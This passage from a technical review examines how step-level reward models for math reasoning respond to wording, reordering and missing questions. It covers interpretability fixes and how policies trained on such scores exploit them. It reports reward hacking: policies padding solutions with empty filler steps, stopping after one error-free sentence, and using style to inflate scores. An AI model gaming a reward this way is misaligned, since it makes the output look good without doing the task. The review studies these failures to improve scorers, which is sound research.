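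Another of its categories contains false statements in an overconfident tone. The open scorers did slightly better on these (64.2 on average) than on ordinary factual errors (61.5), so there is no evidence that the tone made errors harder for them to detect. But the two categories contain different errors, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tone. A proper test would present the same false statement with and without the overconfident tone.

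### Why reordering can change a correct score

Shihab and colleagues treat any score change after reordering as unjustified, because the answer and the set of steps stay the same. This is true for a validity scorer if each step is equally sound in its new place, but not for the mean score from a success scorer. Suppose the policy succeeds 90% of the time before a false step and 10% of the time after it. If the false step is the third of four, a perfect success scorer gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.5. If it is second, the scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.3. The mean falls because more prefixes contain the error, even though the solution is equally wrong.

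This may be one reason why Math-Shepherd and the Skywork scorer, which both estimate success, were the most sensitive to order. Shihab and colleagues instead attribute the loss of correlation to noise unrelated to correctness. By the formula for $\rho'$, the noise would need a standard deviation about 1.3 times that of the original scores to lower Math-Shepherd's correlation from 0.381 to 0.229. The noise explanation also conflicts with their plot of the score distributions, in which the scores of wrong solutions drift upwards while those of right solutions stay roughly the same. Moving good steps to the front, which pushes the false step further back, would produce that pattern.

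### Three attempts to detect the edits

Shihab and colleagues also tried to detect edited solutions automatically, using Math-Shepherd and 1,000 unedited solutions to set the thresholds. The last column of the table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector ranks a random edited solution as more suspicious than a random unedited one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Added steps detected | Reordering detected | False alarms | Area under the curve |
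|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer combined with a language model | 19% | 34% | 5–6% | 0.72 |
| Comparison with normal scores | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Penalty for length | 13% | 22% | 4–5% | 0.63 |

The first detector scores the edited solution with both Math-Shepherd and the prompted Llama-3-8B and takes the lower score. It flags the edit if that score is more than 10% above Math-Shepherd's score for the original. An edit that inflates only the step scorer's (Math-Shepherd's) score therefore goes unrewarded, but the detector still misses most edits.

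The second is a form of conformal prediction, a method that uses a set of known examples to decide which new values are unusual. The team attributes its failure to edited solutions scoring within the normal range. A simpler explanation is that the rule, as they define it, raises an alarm when $-S(\tilde{x})$ is unusually high, which means the score is unusually low. It would therefore miss inflated scores even if an edit pushed them far above the normal range.

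The third subtracts 0.02 per step from the score and raises an alarm if the result rises by more than 10%. By the team's own figures, it detected 22% of reordered solutions but only 13% of those with added steps. The rule should produce this pattern, because reordering incurs no extra penalty, so a higher score still triggers the alarm, while the penalty for added steps cancels part of the increase. Yet the team writes that the rule works against added steps but cannot help with reordering, which leaves the length unchanged.

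The first and third detectors also need the unedited original for comparison. An experimenter has it, but a developer scoring a policy's output does not, because a policy that pads its own solutions never writes an unpadded version. As they stand, these detectors can measure a scorer's weakness in experiments but cannot protect the scorer in use.

### Removing or altering the question

Editing the question shows how much a scorer relies on the solution's text alone. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question, replaced it with one from another problem, or changed its numbers at random. In separate tests, they removed the first half of the solution's steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer. They sampled 32 solutions for each question and measured the absolute change in the last step's score.

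With a small Skywork scorer, removing the question generally changed the scores least. Swapping it changed them more, and changing its numbers had the largest effect, especially on grade-school problems. Removing all the steps also caused large changes. An absolute change doesn't show whether a score rose or fell, so the team also measured how the edits affected best-of-$N$ selection. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over four sets of problems, for a strong policy with 16 candidates per problem and a weak one with 8:

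| Input to the scorer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy, Skywork scorer | Llama-3.2-1B policy, RLHFlow scorer |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 67.4 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 67.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 66.4 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.5 | 29.7 |
| Question from another problem | 64.7 | 23.2 |

Without the question, selection with the Skywork scorer still gained 2.8 points, down from 3.0, and selection with the RLHFlow scorer gained 6.3, down from 8.2. With the wrong question, nearly all of the gain disappeared, and the weak policy did worse than with no selection.

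Xu and colleagues conclude that scorers assess whether a text is coherent, not whether the reasoning solves the problem. Their results only partly support this. A solution usually repeats the facts it needs, so a scorer can often reconstruct the question from it. The first line of the pencil solution, for example, gives both the number of pencils and the size of a pack. The question also indicates how difficult the problem is, but that doesn't help rank candidate solutions to the same question. When the question is present but doesn't fit, the solution is wrong for that question, so a large change in score is correct, and the scorers are evidently comparing the two.

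The tests show that these scorers can rank solutions fairly well from the solution text alone. Because none of the edits changes a phrase while keeping the reasoning intact, the tests do not separate the effect of the wording from that of the mathematics.

Editing the phrase and removing the question in the same test would help to find the cause of a phrase bonus. If a scorer uses "let me verify" as a clue to how easy a problem is, the phrase should raise the score more when the question is missing, because the scorer has fewer other clues. If the bonus comes from annotators or judges who favoured careful-sounding steps, removing the question should change the bonus less. This evidence would be indirect, since a scorer that was never trained on solutions without questions may score them unpredictably.

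## Finding and suppressing phrase features inside the scorer

Text edits test only the phrases that someone thought to try or that a ranking brought up. A scorer might also reward a habit of wording that nobody has named. To look for such habits, researchers study the scorer's activations, the lists of several thousand numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or part of a word). A phrase can change the score only by changing these activations.

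### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe predicts a known quantity $y$ from an activation $h$ by a weighted sum, $\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$. The experimenter fits the weights on one set of texts and tests them on another. If a probe can predict from the fifth layer whether a step contains "let me verify", that layer encodes the information linearly, although the scorer may not use it. The experimenter also has to choose $y$ beforehand, so a probe shares the main weakness of text edits.

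A sparse autoencoder needs no such choice. It is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. In the version that Song and colleagues used, an encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the directions:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = W_d z$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For activations with $d$ entries, training minimises

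$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert z \rVert_1$$

which penalises both a poor reconstruction and the total activity of the features, so that most features stay at zero. To find out what a feature stands for, the experimenter reads the texts on which it is most active. Ideally, one feature would respond to "let me verify" and another to fractions.

The penalty on activity makes features for stock phrases especially likely. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, explain this with an activation that has two parts. A fixed cue, such as the word "wait", has strength $a$ along a single direction. The reasoning around it varies from text to text, so its strength $b$ spreads over $k-1$ other directions. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best sparse code shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and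 drops those that are smaller than that. The share of the second part that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u} \qquad \text{with} \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

When $a = b = 1$, $\lambda/2 = 0.3$ and there are 100 other directions, the cue keeps a coefficient of 0.7. In this case, $u = 3$ and at most 0.3% of the rest remains.

This is a simplified model, but the team's experiments agree with it. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected features that were more active on written reasoning than on other text. They then took a few of the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted them into text without any reasoning. Depending on the combination, this activated 45% to 90% of the features. The models were ordinary language models, not scorers. The result is encouraging for anyone looking for phrase bonuses, because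 features that separate two kinds of text often turn out to detect words. It is also a reason to distrust any interpretation of a feature that nobody has tested by editing text.

### Causal Reward Adjustment

Song and colleagues use autoencoders to correct the scores of two step scorers, Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. They generated 18,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems with several policies, for a total of more than 190,000 steps. They trained one autoencoder for each layer of the scorer, with eight times as many features as the activations have dimensions.

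The next stage looks for features connected with the scorer's mistakes. The team took steps from guided search and labelled a step 1 if it was mathematically wrong but scored high, and 0 otherwise. To see how clearly a feature separates the two groups, they divided the difference between its average activities by the standard error of that difference, which gives a $t$-statistic:

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{v_1/n_1 + v_0/n_0}}$$

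Here $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the feature's activity in each group, and $n$ is the number of steps. They kept features with $|t| > 4$. This threshold screens out differences likely to be due to chance, but small differences can still pass. With 1,000 wrongly rewarded steps and 10,000 others, a feature passes if the group means differ by 0.13 standard deviations.

The correction itself averages over the values that a chosen feature could take. The team sorts the feature's observed values into bins and records how common each bin is. For every step to be scored, they set the feature to the midpoint $z$ of each bin in turn, decode the result into an activation, and let the scorer finish its computation. If $R(x; z)$ is the score that comes out, the adjusted score is

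$$\hat{R}_{\text{CRA}}(x) = \sum_z R(x; z)\,P(z)$$

The false step from earlier scored 0.45, or 0.55 with a verification phrase. If a feature for the phrase is at 0 in 60% of all steps and at 2 in the other 40%, averaging the step's score over those values gives $0.6 \times 0.45 + 0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.49$ with or without the phrase. The phrase then no longer affects which of two steps scores higher. Fixing the feature at 0 would also remove the phrase's effect, but the score would be 0.45. Averaging mainly keeps the general level of the scores unchanged, which matters to a developer who accepts steps above a threshold.

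The table shows accuracy in per cent under guided search with four prefixes kept per round, before and after the correction:

| Policy | Scorer | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Math-Shepherd | 40.1 → 43.7 | 55.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 46.6 → 48.6 | 60.9 → 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math-Shepherd | 77.0 → 80.3 | 96.8 → 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 78.1 → 80.6 | 96.5 → 97.0 |
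| Llama-3.2-3B | Math-Shepherd | 48.3 → 51.7 | 78.1 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 53.9 → 56.4 | 80.1 → 82.1 |
| Mean | | 57.3 → 60.2 | 77.9 → 79.5 |

All twelve cells improve. The tables give no margins of error, but gains this consistent are unlikely to be noise, and a second run with two prefixes per round produced nearly the same averages.

The scores of wrongly rewarded steps fell by only about 0.04 on average, and those of other steps hardly changed. After a drop of that size, the impossible constraint on $x$ that scored 0.973 would still score about 0.93. But a drop of 0.04 can change the choice between two close candidates, and guided search involves many such choices, so the gains in accuracy are plausible. The preprint's appendix illustrates the method with an example that is far from typical, in which the score of a step that confuses a triangle's area with its perimeter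 fell from 0.813 to 0.618.

As a control, the team repeated the procedure with randomly chosen features and saw almost no change in the scores. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the activations would have helped. But a random feature may be inactive on most steps. A stricter control would have used features that are just as active on the wrongly rewarded steps but don't distinguish them from the rest.

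### Whether the chosen features are phrases

Song and colleagues do not identify any of their chosen features as a phrase. Their plots, including those in the appendix, show how active certain features are on the two groups of steps, and the curves are further apart for features with high $t$-statistics. The plots don't label the features with words or include any of the text that activates them, so a feature could represent "let me verify", hyperbolas or long equations.

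The autoencoders also make such a reading difficult. In the Math-Shepherd layer for which the appendix gives figures, the number of active features fell from about 4,100 to 3,600 during training. Activations in that layer have 4,096 entries, so the "sparse" description of an activation is almost as long as the activation itself. It is hard to see how 3,600 features active at once could each represent a separate, nameable property of the text.

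The labels are also a concern. The appendix gives two solutions as further examples of wrongly rewarded reasoning. According to the accompanying text, one wrongly states that two lines are perpendicular, and the other drops a minus sign and ends with 256 instead of −256. The printed solutions contain neither error. The first never mentions perpendicular lines and correctly arrives at $2\sqrt{5}$, and the second keeps the minus sign and ends with −256. Perhaps the wrong versions were printed. If the labels behind the $t$-statistics contain similar mistakes, some of the chosen features only separate correct steps that scored well from the rest.

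### What editing an activation can replace

No single text contains the same reasoning both with and without a phrase, so the method edits the scorer's activations instead of the text. For a known phrase, one can test this substitute by deleting the phrase from the text and comparing the change in score with the change from resetting the feature. Song and colleagues do not report this comparison.

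Either of the two changes could be larger than the other. Later tokens may already have picked up information about the phrase from layers before the one where the feature is reset, so part of the bonus remains. The feature may also respond to more than the phrase, so that resetting it removes some information about the mathematics too. The published formula adds another problem because it sets all the chosen features to the same value $z$ at once. If one feature stands for geometry and another for probability, real steps may never have produced that combination, and the scorer's response to it is poor evidence of how rewording a step would change its score.

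Even a perfect edit would only show what this scorer outputs when the wording is held constant. A scorer that misses sign errors will still miss them after the edit, so its output is not the true causal effect of the reasoning on correctness, though Song and colleagues treat it as such.

A more basic objection is that the method can select features because they signal errors. Wrongly rewarded steps are wrong and score high, while the comparison group contains right steps as well as wrong ones with low scores. Suppose a feature is active when a step cancels a term that might be zero, and the scorer lowers its score a little for this, though not enough. The feature will be more active on wrongly rewarded steps, so the method selects it. Averaging then raises the scores of the steps that deserved the penalty. The $t$-statistic cannot prevent this because it depends only on how active a feature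 is, not on whether the feature raises or lowers the score.

The average fall of 0.04 suggests that the chosen features on balance raised the scores of wrong steps, so the method probably does correct some real faults in the scorer. But it would work equally well on faults unrelated to wording, such as scoring geometry steps too high. Comparing high-scoring wrong steps with low-scoring wrong steps of the same kind would bring the search closer to the cause of the scorer's errors.

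### A step scorer applied to reasoning models

Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to explain a failure. They used it to guide seven policies. At each step, a policy wrote five candidate continuations, each ending at a blank line, and the program kept the one with the highest score. Three of the policies were reasoning models, trained to deliberate at length before answering. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with the scorer:

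| Policy | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning models* | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| *Standard models* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
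| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |

The scorer helped the standard models on every benchmark and hurt the reasoning models in eight cases out of nine. The exception is the distilled DeepSeek model on OlympiadBench, which reaches 41.5% with the scorer. That figure may be a misprint, because without the scorer at least one of four attempts was correct on only 32% of problems.

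To see how the scorer processes the two kinds of text, Dontsov and colleagues trained linear probes on 12,000 steps from each policy to predict the score from each layer's activations. The probes' $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores they account for, began near zero for steps from standard models and rose mainly in the second half of the network. For steps from reasoning models, it exceeded 0.6 from the second layer on.

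The team concludes that the scorer relies on superficial patterns when scoring reasoning models' text, since little of the computation needed to check the mathematics can have happened by the early layers. That is a reasonable guess, but the probe shows only that early activations correlate with the score. Long deliberations contain many short remarks and many repeated calculations, and a scorer that assessed every step correctly might still give the remarks high scores and the calculations mixed ones. Early layers could easily distinguish the two, so their activations would correlate with the score anyway. The probe's results could also be inflated if steps from the same solution were in both the training and test sets, which would matter more for reasoning models because they write many more steps per solution.

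To find which patterns the scorer relies on, Dontsov and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each of the 28 layers on 800 million tokens. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, with about 60 active at a time, which makes it far sparser than those in Causal Reward Adjustment. This sparsity reduces accuracy, and the autoencoder for layer 15, on which the analysis is based, reproduces only 73% of the variation in the activations.

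For each feature in that layer, the team divided its mean activity on reasoning models' text by the sum of its mean activities on both kinds of text. A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally active on both. They kept features that scored above 0.7 in at least 80% of 72 comparisons between policies and datasets, then checked them on 36 further comparisons. Of the 50 features that remained, 10 responded to mathematical expressions, terms or the structure of mathematical prose, and the rest responded to spacing, punctuation, special characters and similar details of presentation.

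The team chose the 40 features for being active on reasoning models' text, without regard to the score. The features are therefore not direct evidence that the scorer relies on style, although the paper presents them that way. Any two groups of writers differ in punctuation and spacing, and a scorer can detect such differences without using them in its scores. To find out which features drive the scores, an experimenter would have to switch them off and see whether the scores change, and Dontsov and colleagues report no such test. None of the features they describe individually detects a verification phrase, though they mention capitalisation in passages where the model comments on its own thinking.

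The failure may have more ordinary causes. Selection helps only if some candidates are better than others, and Qwen3-8B solved only 1 percentage point more MATH-500 problems with four attempts than with one, while Mathstral gained 18 points. Lack of variety can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-OSS could have gained 8 points on OlympiadBench but lost 1. Qwen3-8B's starting accuracy of 74% is also strangely low, since Kang and colleagues measured 97.4% for the same model on MATH-500. A length limit could produce this gap by cutting off long solutions, and scorer guidance that favoured wordy steps would then lower accuracy further. The mismatch between this scorer and reasoning models looks real, but the experiments don't show how much of it is due to wording.

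### Choosing features by editing text

A more direct way to find the right features is to compare pairs of texts that differ only in style. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this for reward models that score whole answers. They generated 500 answers with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type, lists), removed the formatting from a copy of each, and looked for features whose activity changed strongly and consistently between the two versions. They then set the top ten to zero. Several of the best candidates are easy to interpret, such as one that responds to the asterisks around bold text.

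The benchmark, RM-Bench, pairs right and wrong answers. The wrong answer has the better formatting in the hard part, and the right answer does in the easy part. A model indifferent to formatting would do equally well on both. Across six models, the edit raised accuracy on the hard part from 46.2% to 53.5% and lowered it on the easy part from 88.1% to 83.0%. The drop is a sign that the method works, since the models had been getting some easy pairs right because of formatting. But the gap between the two parts shrank only from about 42 points to about 30, so most of the preference for formatting remained. When both answers had the same formatting, accuracy fell by 1 point, a rough indication of how much useful information the edit destroyed.

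In a smaller test that more closely resembles the case of verification phrases, the team added polite wording to the wrong answers. One model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing features found in the same way raised it to 66.0%.

With a known phrase, an autoencoder may not even be necessary. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, wrote answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They took the difference between the average final-layer activations of the two groups, scaled it to length 1 to get a direction $p$, and removed that direction from every activation:

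$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

If a model's score is a weighted sum $w^\top h + b$ of the final activation $h$, removing the component of $h$ along the unit vector $p$ changes the score by $-(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. The average effect of the phrase on the texts used to find $p$ is then exactly zero, whatever the model has learned, so only tests on new texts are informative.

Before the edit, hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average across five models. The edit reduced this penalty in all five. Afterward, the models still sensibly preferred the direct version when they ranked the plain answers correctly, and the hedged version when they ranked them wrongly. The same method also reduced biases related to length and position, but it did not work on flattery of the user or on a preference for the general style of particular language models. A bias about a single phrase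 may therefore be much easier to remove from a scorer than a bias about a whole style of writing.

Removing $p$ from the activation is equivalent to removing it from the weights $w$, because $(w - (w^\top p)\,p)^\top h$ gives the same score. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) edits the weights in this way. It uses controlled rewrites to train some features of an autoencoder to track named attributes, such as length and confidence. To avoid losing useful information, it chooses for each attribute the edit that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on separate validation data within a fixed limit. On the hard part of RM-Bench, combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five models from 52.5% to 60.8%.

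These three methods were developed on models that score whole answers, but the paired-text approach also applies to step scorers. Each pair would be the same step with and without "let me verify", and half of the pairs would use sound steps while the other half would use steps containing an error. An edit would succeed if it removed the score difference within each pair without shrinking the score difference between sound steps and those with errors.

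## What happens when a model is trained against the scorer

If a scorer gives steps extra score for using a certain phrase, the effect may be barely noticeable in ordinary solutions, but it can change how a policy writes all its solutions once the scorer's output becomes the training reward.

### How a small bonus grows

Suppose a policy writes "let me verify" in 1% of its solutions, and the phrase adds 0.1 to a solution's score without affecting its success. Best-of-$N$ selection can make the phrase at most $N$ times as common, because the selected solution can contain it only if at least one of the $N$ candidates does. With eight candidates, the chance that at least one contains it is $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%.

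Reinforcement learning has no such limit. It usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities have changed, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each solution $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. A bonus of $b$ for a phrase therefore multiplies the phrase's odds by $e^{b/\beta}$.

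| Use of the scorer | Solutions with the phrase |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Best of 8 | at most 7.7% |
| Training, $\beta = 0.1$ | 2.7% |
| Training, $\beta = 0.02$ | 60% |
| Training, $\beta = 0.01$ | 99.6% |

Training with a strong penalty favours the phrase less than selection could, but with a weak penalty the phrase ends up in nearly every solution. The size of the bonus matters only relative to the penalty strength $\beta$, so even a small bonus can have a large effect if $\beta$ is small enough. The table shows the result of training to completion, and a developer who stops early will see a smaller change.

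The size of the bonus can matter even less under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method. The policy writes a group of solutions to each problem, and training makes solution $i$ more or less likely according to its advantage, which compares its reward with the group's mean and standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma(r)}$$

If eight wrong solutions would all score 0.30 but the phrase raises four of them to 0.31, the mean is 0.305 and the standard deviation is 0.005. The four solutions with the phrase therefore get an advantage of +1, and the others get −1. The advantages would be the same if the phrase raised the four scores to 0.60. The bonus has less effect when the scores also differ because some solutions are better than others.

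### Needless steps

A policy can also collect a reward repeatedly. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports this in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 policy trained on mathematics problems. The reward was the sum of the step scores plus 5 for a right answer, so six filler steps at 0.9 each added more reward than a right answer did.

When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (score 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Solve" (0.93). Later steps were single words or symbols that still scored 0.12 to 0.20. The total reward was 146, so there must have been more than 140 steps. In these steps, as in a bare "let me verify", the policy announces work without doing it. The main fault is that the total reward is a sum of the step scores. The high early scores may themselves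 be correct, because the scorer learned from rollouts and an empty step may well leave the chance of success unchanged.

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\, 0)$$

With $\eta = 0.9$, the pencil solution's scores of 0.98, 0.12 and 0.80 become 0, −0.78 and −0.10, and a filler step that scores 0.95 adds nothing. Differencing instead subtracts the next step's score from each step's own and gives the final step no score at all. Over a solution with $K$ steps, almost everything cancels:

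$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_1$$

Extra steps in the middle therefore can't raise the total. The table gives the accuracy of the policy on MATH after training:

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9 |
| Answer check | 30.6 |
| Answer check and outcome scorer | 30.6 |
| Answer check and step scores | 11.2 |
| With clipping | 30.3 |
| With differencing | 30.7 |
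| With both | 31.4 |

The 11.2% comes from the first of five passes through the data, because accuracy fell further after that. The remedies prevented this damage, but even together they beat the answer check alone by less than a point. A fixed penalty per step was less reliable. In tests on artificially lengthened solutions, the repetitive version could still receive the higher reward.

Neither clipping nor differencing removes the extra reward a phrase earns. If a phrase raises a doubtful step's score from 0.45 to 0.55, clipping at 0.9 reduces the penalty by the full 0.10. Differencing fixes the total reward, but the training algorithm credits each step with the sum of rewards from that step onward. For step $k$, that sum is $r_k$ plus the reward for the answer, so a phrase that adds 0.1 to $r_k$ also adds 0.1 to the step's credit.

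### Credit from the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the summing itself. They propose that a solution should be worth only as much as its worst step. Steps up to and including the worst one receive its score as their credit, and later steps receive zero. In practice, they approximate this by reweighting the scores before adding them:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

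Low scores get large weights, and as the constant $T$ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score.

One of their training examples shows the difference. The policy wrote three steps of planning and six steps of solving, and got the problem wrong. Their scorer can give negative scores, and $T$ is 1:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
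| Credit from the sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Credit after reweighting | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

The sum makes all the planning steps more likely and all the solving steps less likely, including the two solving steps that scored well. A policy trained this way learns to plan without solving anything. After reweighting, every step becomes less likely, and step 5, where the first error occurs, drops the most.

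In these experiments, training on the plain sum of the step scores collapsed almost immediately. With reweighting, training on the scorer alone reached about the same accuracy as training on checked answers, in 30% as many steps. The best policy, which also had checked answers for a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3% on five sets of competition and university-level problems. The scorer was also good enough for selection. Choosing among 1,024 solutions by the reweighted scores raised accuracy on MATH from 42.4% to 62.6%. This use of the scorer differed from the training run that collapsed both because it selected solutions instead of training a model and because it reweighted the scores.

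Scoring a solution by its worst step protects against filler but not against a phrase that raises that step's score. It also favours short solutions, because fewer steps mean fewer chances of a low score. Cheng and colleagues observed policies that stopped after one step or wrote none, and they changed how they compute the baseline for comparing solutions to prevent this. Training on checked answers can also fail, because long, repetitive solutions that the checker wrongly marked correct could make training collapse within five updates.

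### Measuring the share due to style

The needless steps show that policies exploit scorers, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from wording. Tiwari and colleagues tried to measure that share in *Reward Under Attack* (ICML 2026).

In tests on ordinary solutions, rewording changed the mean score of the Qwen and Skywork scorers by at most 0.04. The results for solutions paired with an unrelated question are unreliable because they are reported inconsistently. The Skywork scorer reacted more strongly according to the text, but the Qwen scorer did according to the summary table. In a separate test, searching directly for token sequences that raise the scores of flawed solutions worked well against a small Skywork scorer but not against larger ones.

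Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems, with the scorer's output as the only reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, the mean score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems.

To separate style from content, the researchers had the trained policy solve problems from AIME 2025, then reworded its solutions while trying to keep the mathematics the same.

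| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. The team attributes this share to style and the remaining 0.226 to content.

This is the best available evidence that training magnifies a scorer's response to wording, but the 43% could be too high or too low. It is too high if the rewording damaged some of the mathematics, or if rewording also lowers the scores of untrained solutions. The earlier tests suggest that rewording has little effect on untrained solutions, but they used a Skywork scorer with 7 billion parameters, not the small one used in training. The experiment lacks a control in which the untrained policy's solutions are reworded and scored with the small scorer.

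The estimate is too low if wording also explains part of what the team calls content. Replacing "let me verify" with "going over this" changes the words but keeps the claim that a check took place, so any reward for that claim remains. Any reward for extra length or elaborate formatting remains too. Accuracy on the training problems is still near zero, so there is little reason to think the remaining 0.226 reflects better reasoning.

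The choice of policy and problems also made exploitation more likely. When a policy almost never finds the right answer, training has little to reinforce except the scorer's mistakes. Training on step scores can work when the policy has a realistic chance of success, as Mistral-7B's gains with Math-Shepherd showed. This experiment used problems far beyond the policy's ability, so it doesn't show what usually happens.

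The same policy failed differently when trained against the Qwen scorer, which checks for errors. The policy's reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and its accuracy fell to zero, because it answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stopped. That sentence contains no error, so a high validity score for it is correct. The mistake was rewarding solutions for having no errors without requiring an answer. Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum step score as the reward, so taking the minimum does not prevent this failure by itself.

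Larger policies can collapse too. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy with 7 billion parameters eventually wrote a single step and stopped. The policy also exploited a second scorer, trained on the first one's judgments, by putting its entire solution into one long step.

### Limiting when the scorer counts

Several remedies limit the scorer's influence without changing the scorer itself. The simplest is to stop using it partway through training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trains a policy that edits videos by calling tools. It adds a judge's ratings of individual turns to the reward for the finished task. After 30 updates, the ratings kept rising while task performance fell. The policy kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result.

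Lowering the weight of the ratings to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. The policy then reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than under a fixed weight, even though neither was directly rewarded any longer. Some of that reflection probably helped with the task. The schedule limits how long the policy can exploit the judge's errors, but the developer has to know roughly when exploitation begins.

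Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use step scores only where checked answers provide no guidance. Under GRPO, a group in which every solution is wrong has identical rewards, so all the advantages are zero. This is common on hard problems. A policy that solves a problem 10% of the time still fails all eight attempts with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. VeriGate uses the answer check whenever some solutions in a group are right and others wrong, and the step scores when all are wrong. In that case, each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later ones,

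$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

where $S_i$ is the number of steps in solution $i$. Training then subtracts the group's mean credit and divides by the standard deviation.

Averaging the reported accuracies over six sets of problems gives the following results for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and the Qwen scorer:

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8 |
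| Product of step scores, all problems | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step credits, all problems | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from restricting the scorer to failed groups, however the step scores enter the reward. The gain over the answer check is 3 points and comes mainly from the AMC set, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The headline figure of 20% is an average of relative improvements, which gives AMC even more weight. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, the gain was 1.6 points. With that policy, even applying the product of step scores to every problem gave a result only 1 point below the answer check, so severe exploitation is not inevitable.

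The team also examined the wrong solutions that got high scores after training on the product. These were longer than wrong solutions with low scores and used certain stylistic and structural words much more often. This is consistent with the scorer rewarding wording, but longer solutions also contain more connecting words, and the team did not test whether editing the words changed the scores.

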